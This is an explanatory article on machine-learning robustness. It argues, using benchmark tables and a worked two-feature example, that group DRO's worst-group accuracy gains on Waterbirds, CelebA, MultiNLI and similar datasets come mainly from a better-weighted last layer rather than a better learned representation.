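# Why group distributionally robust optimization barely improves the learned representation

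## Worst-group accuracy, group DRO and the balanced refit

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to do well on each of several known groups of examples, including small ones. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all training examples, which small groups barely affect. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied the method to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Combined with strong regularization, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

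A gain of that size could arise because the network extracts better information from its inputs, or because its final layer weights much the same information better. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) separated the two possibilities by refitting only the final layer of each network on data with equal group sizes. After the refit, most of group DRO's advantage over ordinary training disappeared. How strong this evidence is depends on how the groups, the two training objectives and the refit work.

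### Spurious correlation in Waterbirds

A core feature is the property that defines a label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built by cutting birds out of photographs from the CUB dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, have the label "waterbird", and all other species have the label "landbird". The scenes show either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

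In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. The dataset is small and artificial, but researchers still use it. For example, *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses it as the real-data test of a new statistical method.

The two labels and two backgrounds combine to form four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes in the training and validation sets, and the shares are calculated from those counts.

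| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 |

The minority groups, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) and most later work call them, are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. These images break the correlation between bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right and every image in these two groups wrong.

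Worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups, reveals such a classifier. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% WGA. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it measures performance on data with the same skew.

In the validation and test sets, by contrast, half of the images of each bird type have a water background and half have a land background. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split because a skewed test set would contain too few minority images to measure accuracy on them. They also warned that practitioners would usually take the validation set from the training data, so it would have the same skew. This warning also applies to the balanced refit, which needs held-out minority examples.

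Other datasets follow the same scheme. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour, the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. But Izmailov and colleagues define the groups in the satellite-image dataset FMOW by world region alone, rather than by combining a label with a spurious feature.

### The two training objectives

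Let Lₖ stand for the average loss over the nₖ training images of group k, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It chooses the network's parameters θ to minimize the average loss over all n images, which is a sum over groups weighted by size:

ERM: minimize over θ the sum Σₖ (nₖ / n) Lₖ(θ)

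On Waterbirds the weights are the shares in the table above, so the 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. If all groups had the same loss, halving the loss on those 56 images would lower the objective less than cutting the loss on landbirds on land by 1%. Lowering the loss on the smallest group therefore reduces the ERM objective only if it barely raises the loss on the largest group.

Group DRO replaces the weighted sum with a maximum:

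Group DRO: minimize over θ the maximum over k of Lₖ(θ)

Group DRO takes its name from distributionally robust optimization, an older family of methods that specify a set of distributions from which the test data might come and minimize the expected loss under the worst of them. A broad set, such as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, protects against many shifts but also includes implausible ones, which can make the classifier needlessly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues used prior knowledge to narrow the set to mixtures of the known groups. The expected loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest group loss. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, which gives the maximum above.

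Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know in advance that the background is the problem and record it for all 4,795 images. The classifier does not need group labels at test time.

### How group DRO training proceeds

One could minimize the maximum by finding the worst group at each step and training on that group alone. An earlier algorithm did much the same, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves gradually. It keeps one weight qₖ for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats three steps:

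1. Measure the current loss Lₖ of each group.
2. Multiply each weight qₖ by exp(ν Lₖ), where ν is a small positive step size, and rescale the weights so that they again sum to 1.
3. Take one gradient step on the weighted loss Σₖ qₖ Lₖ, in which each image of group k has weight qₖ / nₖ.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) write the update in this form in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In practice, the losses are computed on small random batches, so each batch slightly changes both the group weights and the network. Sagawa and colleagues measured a difference of less than 5% in running time between group DRO and ordinary training.

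Because step 2 is exponential, a persistent gap in loss between two groups has a compounding effect on their weights. If ν = 0.01 and one group's loss stays one unit above another's, its weight relative to the other grows by about 1% per step, or twentyfold over 300 steps. When the network improves on the higher-loss group, the gap closes and the growth stops. If that group's loss drops below the other's, its relative weight falls. The weights can stop changing only when the groups that still have appreciable weight have equal losses.

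A group's weight differs from the weight of each image in it. If all four Waterbirds groups had q = 1/4, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would count about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the algorithm's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. This guarantee does not extend to the deep networks they trained, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters. They reported that the algorithm still behaved well on those networks.

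*Contextures* (2025) classes group DRO as reweighting in which the weights change during training, and ERM as the special case in which every example keeps the same weight throughout. Sagawa and colleagues showed that for convex losses, under mild conditions, the group DRO solution also minimizes the loss under some fixed weighting, so changing the weights achieves nothing that well-chosen fixed weights would not. For non-convex losses they gave a counterexample with two data points and one parameter, in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

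The usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's weights when the rest of the network is fixed, so group DRO on a fixed representation arrives at a last layer that some fixed reweighting would also produce. Any benefit beyond that of reweighting would have to come through the earlier layers, where the loss is not convex. The counterexample shows that such a benefit is possible in principle, but not that real networks obtain it.

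### The balanced refit

A classification network has two parts. All layers but the last turn the input into a vector, called the representation. The last layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of the representation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts a class from the total, called the logit. In ResNet-50, the image network used in most Waterbirds experiments, the representation has 2,048 coordinates.

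In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ERM-trained network on ordinary Waterbirds test images, on the same birds without their backgrounds, and on the same backgrounds without the birds. The logit of a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for its two parts. The network apparently processed bird and background almost independently and added up the evidence at the end. If the problem is that the background has too much weight in that sum, new last-layer weights may be enough to fix it.

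They called their procedure for finding such weights deep feature reweighting (DFR). The term used here is balanced refit, and it runs as follows.

1. Take a trained network, discard its last layer and freeze everything else.
2. Pass held-out images through the frozen network and store their representations, rescaled so that each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each other group. In the Waterbirds validation set the smallest groups have 133 images, so a balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532.
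4. Fit a new last layer from scratch by logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty matters because the regression has 2,048 weights and only about 500 examples, so without a penalty it could fit those examples perfectly by chance. An ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes irrelevant coordinates from the regression. To choose the penalty's strength, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the validation data for each of seven candidate values, compared WGA on the other half, and then refitted on all of the validation data with the best value. Removing the penalty lowered WGA after the refit from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

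Averaging helps for a related reason. Each balanced sample leaves out most of the examples in the larger groups, and ten samples together include more of them. On CelebA, a single fit gave 85% worst-group accuracy, and averaging three fits gave 88.6%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set instead of held-out data. WGA then reached 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, against 92.9% and 88.3% with held-out images. Part of the Waterbirds difference may be due to sample size, since the training set has only 56 images of its smallest group, which limits a balanced sample to 224. Another likely cause is that the network has already fitted its training images almost perfectly, minority images included, so the last layer is refitted on representations that separate the classes more cleanly than those of new images do.

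Retraining more than the last layer did not improve worst-group accuracy (WGA). In this comparison on the balanced Waterbirds data, retraining either the last layer or the last two layers gave 93.1% WGA. Retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining the entire network from scratch gave 35.6%. The balanced set has only a few hundred images, which is enough to fit a linear classifier but far too few to train an image network.

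### What a comparison of refits can detect

The balanced refit began as a way to improve a classifier with little compute. Izmailov and colleagues then used it to evaluate networks. For each network, they recorded base WGA, the worst-group accuracy of the network as trained, and refit WGA, the worst-group accuracy after a balanced refit.

Base WGA depends on both the representation and the last layer. It is low when the representation carries little information about the core feature, and also when the representation has that information but the last layer puts too much weight on the spurious feature. A refit trains a new last layer for every network with the same procedure and the same balanced data, so the remaining differences in WGA come from the representations rather than from how the original last layers weighted the features.

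If group DRO makes the core feature easier to read from the representation, a group DRO network should keep an advantage over an ERM network after both are refit. If group DRO only improves the weighting, it should beat ERM on base WGA and tie on refit WGA. In that case, a refit should also do little for a successful group DRO network, because its last layer is already close to the best available. Izmailov and colleagues report that their best group DRO runs did not improve with a refit.

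Both networks are refit on the same held-out images, so neither gains an advantage from the extra data. The refit uses group labels that plain ERM does not use, so comparing a refitted ERM network with a group DRO network that was not refitted would mix the effect of the representation with the effect of the extra data.

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, arrived independently at almost the same test while comparing supervised with unsupervised training. They fitted one linear classifier on data from the skewed training distribution and another on a small amount of data from the shifted test distribution, both on top of the same frozen representation. The difference in accuracy between the two on shifted test data is what they call the linear head bias:

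linear head bias = accuracy with the new last layer − accuracy with the old last layer

They subtract it from the total loss of accuracy under the shift and attribute the remainder to the representation. They measure accuracy on all the shifted data, whereas Izmailov and colleagues use worst-group accuracy, but the reasoning is the same.

Refit WGA measures the information that a linear classifier can decode from the representation. It could miss a core feature that can only be recovered nonlinearly, for instance by multiplying two coordinates, even if a network with further layers could recover it. Linear decoding is the appropriate standard for predicting how the network itself will behave, because the network's last layer is also linear, but refit WGA may not capture everything one might mean by a good representation. Because the refit uses around 500 images, the result depends both on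 whether an ideal set of weights exists and on how easily a regression can find the core feature in a small sample.

### A two-feature example

We can calculate all of these quantities exactly for a representation with only two coordinates. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature c is y plus standard normal noise. The spurious feature s is also +1 or −1 and equals y in 95% of cases, as the background does in Waterbirds. Given the label, c and s are independent. The majority is the examples with s = y, and the minority is those with s = −y.

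With unlimited training data, the best last layer under ERM computes the log-odds of the label, which is the sum of the evidence from each feature. For the normally distributed c the evidence is 2c. For s it is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or about 2.94, with the sign of s:

ERM logit: 2c + 2.94s

The classifier predicts +1 when this total is positive. On a minority example, s favors the wrong class, so the prediction is correct only if c exceeds 1.47 on the correct side. The average value of c on that side is 1, so the prediction is usually wrong. Accuracy is about 99% on the majority and 32% on the minority, or 96% overall. For data with a 95% correlation, no classifier that uses these two features does better on average, so the ERM solution is optimal by ERM's own standard.

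In balanced data, s agrees with y half of the time, so the evidence from s is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and the best logit is 2c. Refitting the last layer on this data brings accuracy to 84% in both groups. WGA rises by 52 points although neither coordinate of the representation has changed. Overall accuracy on data with the original skew falls from 96% to 84%, because the classifier no longer uses s, which agrees with y 95% of the time in that data.

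Group DRO on the same two coordinates gives the same last layer as the balanced refit. Under the ERM solution, the logistic loss is about 0.04 on the majority and 1.6 on the minority, so the algorithm raises the minority's weight. If the minority has a share q of the total weight, the best logit is 2c + ln((1 − q)/q) s. The coefficient of s is 2.94 at q = 0.05, falls to 1.39 at q = 0.2 and reaches zero at q = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of about 0.36 and the weights stop changing. No other last layer has a lower worst-group loss, because the logit 2c minimizes the average of the two losses and makes them equal, and the worse loss is never below the average.

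After a balanced refit, ERM and group DRO both have a WGA of 84%, which correctly indicates that they learned the core feature equally well here, since both use the same c. Base WGA is 32% for ERM and 84% for group DRO, so a researcher who saw only those figures might well conclude that group DRO had learned the core feature better.

To check that the test can also give the opposite result, suppose that another training method does improve the core feature, halving the standard deviation of the noise in c. The evidence from c is then 8c.

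| Noise in c | Last layer fitted by | Logit | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERM | 2c + 2.94s | 99% | 32% |
| 1 | Balanced refit or group DRO | 2c | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | ERM | 8c + 2.94s | over 99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | Balanced refit or group DRO | 8c | 98% | 98% |

Refit WGA rises from 84% to 98%, so the comparison would detect the better feature. Base WGA also rises, from 32% to 90% under ERM, because strong evidence from c can outweigh s even when the last layer still uses s. A high base WGA can therefore result from either a better feature or a better weighting.

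Refit WGA cannot show whether a training method has removed the spurious feature. Suppose a method leaves c as noisy as before but removes s from the representation. The last layer then has only c to work with, so base WGA is 84% even under ERM, and a refit leaves it at 84%. This matches the refit WGA of the original representation, even though removing s matters for robustness. Equal refit WGA therefore supports the conclusion that the core feature is no easier to decode, but it does not establish that the two representations are the same. Checking whether the spurious feature is still there requires a separate test. In some of their experiments, Izmailov and colleagues did this by fitting a second linear classifier to predict the spurious feature instead of the label.

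## ERM and group DRO representations compared on standard benchmarks

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues applied the refit test to six datasets, four of images and two of text. One lacks the group labels that group DRO needs for training. On the other five, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was on average 19.1 points higher than ERM's before the balanced refit and 0.1 points higher after it.

The near-tie between ERM and group DRO representations is stronger evidence on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, for example, a network never trained on the dataset does almost as well after a refit as networks that were, so training with either objective can improve the representation only slightly.

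### Datasets and starting networks

| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 56 (1%) | ResNet-50 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 (1%) | ResNet-50 |
| FMOW | One of 62 building or land-use types | World region | 1,582 (2%) | ResNet-50 |
| CXR-14 | Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Chest drain | Unknown | DenseNet-121 |
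| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 1,521 (1%) | BERT |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic category | 12,731 (5%) | BERT |

In MultiNLI, the second sentence of a pair may contradict the first, follow from it, or do neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in the contradicting pairs. The smallest group therefore contains the pairs where the second sentence follows from the first but includes a negation. For CivilComments, Izmailov and colleagues used a coarse version with four groups, in which the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions any of eight categories of gender, sexuality, race or religion.

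CXR-14 contains chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The training images have no labels for the drain, so group DRO and group reweighting can't be used. Because 95% of the training images are negative, Izmailov and colleagues measured AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. They computed it separately for sick patients with and without a drain and reported the lower value.

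Every network in the comparison started from pretrained weights. The image networks had been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and BERT, a language model, had been trained on books and English Wikipedia.

### Training methods and tuning

Besides ERM and group DRO, the comparison includes two simpler methods. Group reweighting samples training examples so that each group appears equally often. Class reweighting balances the labels in the same way and needs no group information. Unlike group DRO, which adjusts its group weights during training, both methods keep their sampling weights fixed.

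Izmailov and colleagues used early stopping for group DRO, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation worst-group accuracy. They also used it for the reweighting methods on datasets where this accuracy fell during training. They did not use it for ERM.

The methods also received very different amounts of tuning. For ERM and the reweighting methods, Izmailov and colleagues used one learning rate and one weight decay from earlier work across all the image datasets. On the text datasets, they tuned only the learning rate and chose it for average accuracy.

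For group DRO they ran a grid search on each dataset and chose the setting with the best validation worst-group accuracy. The grid varied the learning rate, the weight decay and a constant C that Sagawa and colleagues had introduced. With this constant, the objective becomes

minimize over θ the maximum over k of Lₖ(θ) + C/√nₖ

The added term compensates for a network's tendency to fit a small group's training examples better than new examples from that group. With C = 5, the term is 0.67 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.08 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training continues to emphasize the small group after its training loss has fallen. The grid had 18 settings each for Waterbirds and CelebA, 24 for FMOW, 16 for MultiNLI and 9 for CivilComments. Waterbirds and CelebA also had a separate sweep over weight decay.

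### Worst-group accuracy before and after the refit

The table gives percentages for ERM and early-stopped group DRO. The number after ± is the standard deviation over three runs, where Izmailov and colleagues report one. The leads and averages are calculated from their figures.

| Dataset | ERM, base | ERM, refit | Group DRO, base | Group DRO, refit | Group DRO lead, base | Group DRO lead, refit |
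|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 ± 2.0 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | +21.8 | −1.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 ± 2.1 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | 90.6 ± 1.6 | 91.1 ± 0.1 | +46.6 | +1.7 |
| FMOW | 31.4 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 80.4 | 77.3 | +19.4 | −1.5 |
| Average | 54.6 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | +19.1 | +0.1 |

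After the refit, group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks on all five datasets and reverses on two. Nearly all of the change comes from ERM, which gains 20.1 points on average. Later work suggests that this gain comes from balanced data, not merely additional data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), retraining the last layer brought significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

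Refitting the last layer raises group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points on average, all of it from FMOW. On the other four datasets, the accuracy changes by −0.8, +0.5, −0.2 and −3.1 points. This fits the earlier observation that the best group DRO runs do not benefit from a refit. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the FMOW gain to the dates of the images. The training images are from before 2016 and the validation and test images are from 2016 and 2017, so the refit also adapts the last layer to newer images.

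They conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by finding a better last layer. Refit WGA alone cannot fully establish this, because removing the spurious feature from the representation would produce the same pattern. The table does support the narrower conclusion that group DRO barely made the core feature easier to decode.

On CivilComments, refit WGA understates what the group DRO representation allows. Group DRO's original last layer is itself a linear classifier on that representation, and it reached 80.4%, while the refit layer reached only 77.3%. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the refitting procedure does not guarantee the best linear classifier.

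One way to allow for this is to score each network with the better of its two last layers. Group DRO's average lead is then 0.9 points instead of 0.1. This calculation somewhat favors group DRO, because its original last layer was trained for the worst group and ERM's was not. Even so, the lead is less than a twentieth of its original size.

### Group and class reweighting

The comparison includes the two reweighting methods to check whether the result is specific to group DRO. The table below gives worst-group accuracy before and after the refit, with early stopping on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

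| Dataset | Class reweighting | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.5 → 89.1 | 77.4 → 90.7 |
| CelebA | 76.8 → 89.6 | 83.7 → 89.8 |
| FMOW | 30.5 → 40.9 | 31.2 → 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.0 → 72.2 | 62.0 → 71.6 |
| CivilComments | 78.9 → 76.9 | 74.7 → 77.0 |

Across the four methods, refit WGA varies by at most 2.0 points on any one dataset, while base WGA varies by 46.6 points on CelebA and by about 20 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Although the methods weight the same examples very differently, a new last layer performs about equally well on the representations they produce.

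On CivilComments, class reweighting reached 78.9% before any refit, almost the same as ERM after a balanced refit, and it used group labels only to choose the checkpoint. About 89% of the training comments are not toxic, so a bias toward the larger class probably explains much of ERM's weakness on this dataset, and the demographic mentions explain only part of it.

Retraining the last layer can also correct such a bias. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that class balancing was unnecessary when training the whole network, as long as the classes were balanced when retraining the last layer.

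Class reweighting is also the only alternative to ERM in the CXR-14 results. Before the refit, it raised the worse of the two AUC values from 68.8 to 71.3. After the refit, ERM reached 71.6 and class reweighting reached 72.5, so its lead fell from 2.5 points to 0.9.

The refit differed on this dataset because the labeled data include no healthy patients with a chest drain, so not all combinations of disease and drain could be balanced. Izmailov and colleagues instead fitted the new last layer on all of the validation data without balancing. The result is consistent with the others but provides no further information about group DRO.

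### How small a difference the data could reveal

Three runs per method is a small sample, and group DRO's results on FMOW, MultiNLI and CivilComments are single figures without standard deviations. For Waterbirds and CelebA, a rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations, using Welch's method, gives 95% confidence intervals for group DRO's lead after the refit of −2.8 to +0.4 points on Waterbirds and −0.5 to +3.9 points on CelebA.

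The CelebA interval is compatible with a real improvement in the representation, but its upper end is less than a tenth of group DRO's 46.6-point lead before the refit. No such interval can be computed for the other three datasets, though the spread for other methods gives some idea of the noise. On MultiNLI, refit WGA had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for class reweighting and 1.3 for group reweighting, so group DRO's 0.7-point lead could easily come from the choice of random seed.

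Izmailov and colleagues write that early-stopped group DRO typically keeps a small advantage after the refit, and their table shows one on three of five datasets. The result therefore doesn't prove that the two representations are equally good. Group DRO could have a consistent advantage of about a point that these experiments would probably miss.

#### The effect of unequal tuning

The unequal tuning affects the base and refit comparisons differently. It probably exaggerates group DRO's 19.1-point lead before the refit. Group DRO was carefully tuned and ERM was barely tuned, but ERM also does better when its settings and checkpoint are chosen by validation worst-group accuracy.

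The same imbalance makes the tie after the refit more convincing, because group DRO had many more attempts and used group labels for every training example, yet did not produce a clearly better representation. However, Izmailov and colleagues chose the group DRO settings by base WGA, so another setting in the grid might have had a better representation and a worse last layer. The comparison covers the group DRO network that a practitioner would have chosen, which may not have the best representation that group DRO can produce.

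Differences of one or two points are also small compared with the effect of routine choices in ERM training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Refit WGA ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%, and group DRO's 89.9% is well within that range. On CelebA, four combinations gave between 85.6% and 88.3%.

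#### Whether the refit can detect a better representation

A tie would mean little if refit WGA were always about the same. It is not. When Izmailov and colleagues kept ERM and replaced the network, refit WGA rose by much more than it did with any change of objective:

- On Waterbirds, ConvNext Large, a newer image network with more extensive pretraining, reached 97.2%, against 91.1% for ResNet-50.
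- On FMOW, ConvNext Small reached 50.6%, against 41.6% for ResNet-50.
- On MultiNLI, the language model DeBERTa-Large reached 84.8%, against 73.8% for BERT in the same set of experiments.

The test can also detect when a training method makes the representation worse. On FMOW, refit WGA was 30% after training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, and 42% after training without any augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes detailed satellite images too hard to learn from.

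They trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14. On every dataset except CXR-14, refit WGA rose roughly linearly with ordinary average accuracy. Networks that classified typical examples better therefore usually encoded the core feature better too, even though their training data contained the spurious correlation. Switching the objective from ERM to group DRO did not have a comparably large effect.

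### What pretraining leaves to learn

Pretraining may also explain the tie. If the starting network already encodes the core feature well, networks trained with either objective inherit that encoding, and the comparison is weak evidence of what a network would learn from either objective without pretraining.

Izmailov and colleagues took pretrained networks that had not been trained on the benchmark dataset and fitted a new last layer on group-balanced data from it. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same with ResNet-50 on CelebA. The last column of the table shows what ERM training on the dataset added.

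| Dataset | Network | Refit WGA without training on the dataset | Refit WGA after ERM training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 4.7 |
| Waterbirds | ConvNext Large | 94.0 | 94.3 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 88.3 | 15.2 |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 37.4 | 73.8 | 36.4 |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 | 23.0 |

#### Waterbirds

The objection is serious for Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with features trained only on ImageNet already reaches 88.2% refit WGA, within three points of both the ERM and group DRO networks in the main comparison. The ConvNext Large network in the table was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, and further training improved its refit WGA by only 0.3 points. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially with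 large-scale pretraining.

An earlier experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained ResNet-50 by ERM on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7% after training on the usual data, which has a 95% correlation, and 94.7% with no correlation. It was 94.0% even when the training data contained no minority images. With pretrained weights, the spurious correlation hardly harms the encoding of the bird, so a robust objective has little to correct.

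#### CelebA and MultiNLI

CelebA and MultiNLI provide better tests. On CelebA, training on the dataset accounts for about 15 points of ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy after the refit, and both ERM and group DRO have three runs. Group DRO's lead over ERM before the refit is also largest on CelebA, at 46.6 points. The refit reduces that lead to 1.7 points.

On MultiNLI, a linear classifier on the pretrained BERT representation reaches 37.4% WGA, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Nearly everything such a classifier can use for this task was therefore learned during training with ERM or group DRO, yet the two ended 0.7 points apart. This is the strongest evidence in these data against the pretraining objection, although group DRO's base lead was only 6.0 points and its figure has no standard deviation.

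#### FMOW

FMOW is an imperfect dataset for this purpose, although its satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs and every network that Izmailov and colleagues tried had a higher refit WGA after training on FMOW than before. Its groups are world regions, with Europe supplying 45% of the training images and Africa 2%. The aim is good accuracy in the small regions, and a classifier may legitimately use the region to achieve it. A balanced refit therefore gives the small regions more weight, whereas on Waterbirds it reduces the influence of a misleading feature.

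The difference in years also complicates the result, because some of the gains from refitting, 10.2 points for ERM and 9.4 for group DRO, must come from adapting to newer images. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, since both were refit on the same images. But group DRO led by only 1.7 points before the refit, so there was little advantage to explain.

#### Networks trained from scratch

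Training networks with both objectives from random weights would remove the influence of pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues both trained networks from scratch, but they report refits of those networks only for ERM.

| Dataset | Base WGA from scratch | Refit WGA from scratch | Refit WGA with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.9 | 53.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 39.8 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
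| MultiNLI | 26.0 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

ERM from scratch leaves much room for improvement on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but group DRO would not necessarily do better. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the poor result on Waterbirds to how hard it is to learn useful image features from so few training images. CelebA has about 34 times as many, and ERM from scratch comes within 3.3 points of the pretrained network on it. Training group DRO from scratch on CelebA would be an obvious next experiment, but neither paper includes it.

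Some of Kirichenko and colleagues' smaller experiments allow an indirect estimate. In ColorMNIST, handwritten digits are grouped into five classes of two digits each, and the digit's color is the spurious feature. They trained a small convolutional network by ERM at different strengths of correlation between color and label, then refitted its last layer on randomly colored digits.

With a 95% correlation, base WGA was 40.8% and refit WGA was 91.6%. The same network trained on data with no correlation reached 94.5%. If that is about the best this network can do, a perfect robust objective could raise refit WGA by roughly 3 points. With a 99.5% correlation, refit WGA was 80.4%, which leaves room for about 14 points. ERM can therefore learn a good core feature without pretraining, but it does so less well when examples that break the correlation are very rare. These gaps estimate the most that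 group DRO could add, not how much it would add in practice.

### Evidence from a second team

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, came close to replicating the main result. They independently developed their method at the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues. It splits the training data in two, trains a network by ERM on one part, and retrains only the last layer on the other, using group DRO instead of logistic regression on balanced samples.

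In one experiment on Waterbirds, the method used in the first step changed while the second step stayed the same. The network was again a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method used to train the representation | WGA after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 |
| Group reweighting | 88.8 |
| Group DRO | 88.6 |

The ERM representation beat the group DRO representation by 1.6 points, close to its 1.2-point lead on Waterbirds in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues. The agreement is useful because the two comparisons used different held-out data and different methods of fitting the last layer.

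This experiment is still a small piece of evidence, and it gives no reason to think that ERM features are better. Nguyen and colleagues report no error bars for it, and it covers only one dataset, the one where most of the performance comes from pretraining. In a similar experiment with 30% of the training data held out, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.15 points over three seeds. The held-out data contained only 18 waterbirds on land.

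Their results on other datasets bear less directly on the question. They compared ERM followed by last-layer retraining with group DRO on the whole network. Both methods used only the training split to train the network, and the ERM method reserved 30% of it for retraining the last layer. Except on CivilComments, the group DRO figures are the ones Sagawa and colleagues published.

| Dataset | ERM, last layer retrained with group DRO | Group DRO on the whole network |
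|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 68.6 | 70.5 |

The CivilComments figures are lower than those of Izmailov and colleagues because Nguyen and colleagues evaluated 16 overlapping groups instead of four. The table does not isolate the effect of the representation, because nobody refitted the last layer of the group DRO networks. But it shows that a classifier built on an ERM representation can perform about as well as a fully trained group DRO network, without the extra validation images that the usual balanced refit uses.

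On MultiNLI, Nguyen and colleagues reached 77.9% with a new last layer on an ERM representation, whereas Izmailov and colleagues reached 72.6% with their balanced refit. Nguyen and colleagues could fit their layer on about 62,000 sentence pairs, while a balanced sample of the validation set has only 3,678 because its smallest group has 613. The two teams also trained their networks differently, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the balanced refit understates how well the ERM representation can perform on this dataset by more than the 0.7 points that separate ERM from group DRO.

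Nguyen and colleagues also applied group DRO to an ERM network, adjusting only the last layer in one version and every layer in the other, with the same 30% of the data. Adjusting every layer gave lower worst-group accuracy than adjusting only the last layer on three datasets: 79.8% against 90.2% on Waterbirds, 78.3% against 90.4% on CelebA, and 75.1% against 78.0% on MultiNLI. On CivilComments both versions reached 69.1%. If the ERM representation were the obstacle, adjusting every layer should have helped. Overfitting to the few minority examples is a likely reason it didn't, so the experiment is better evidence that a representation is hard to improve with few minority examples than of what group DRO could do with many.

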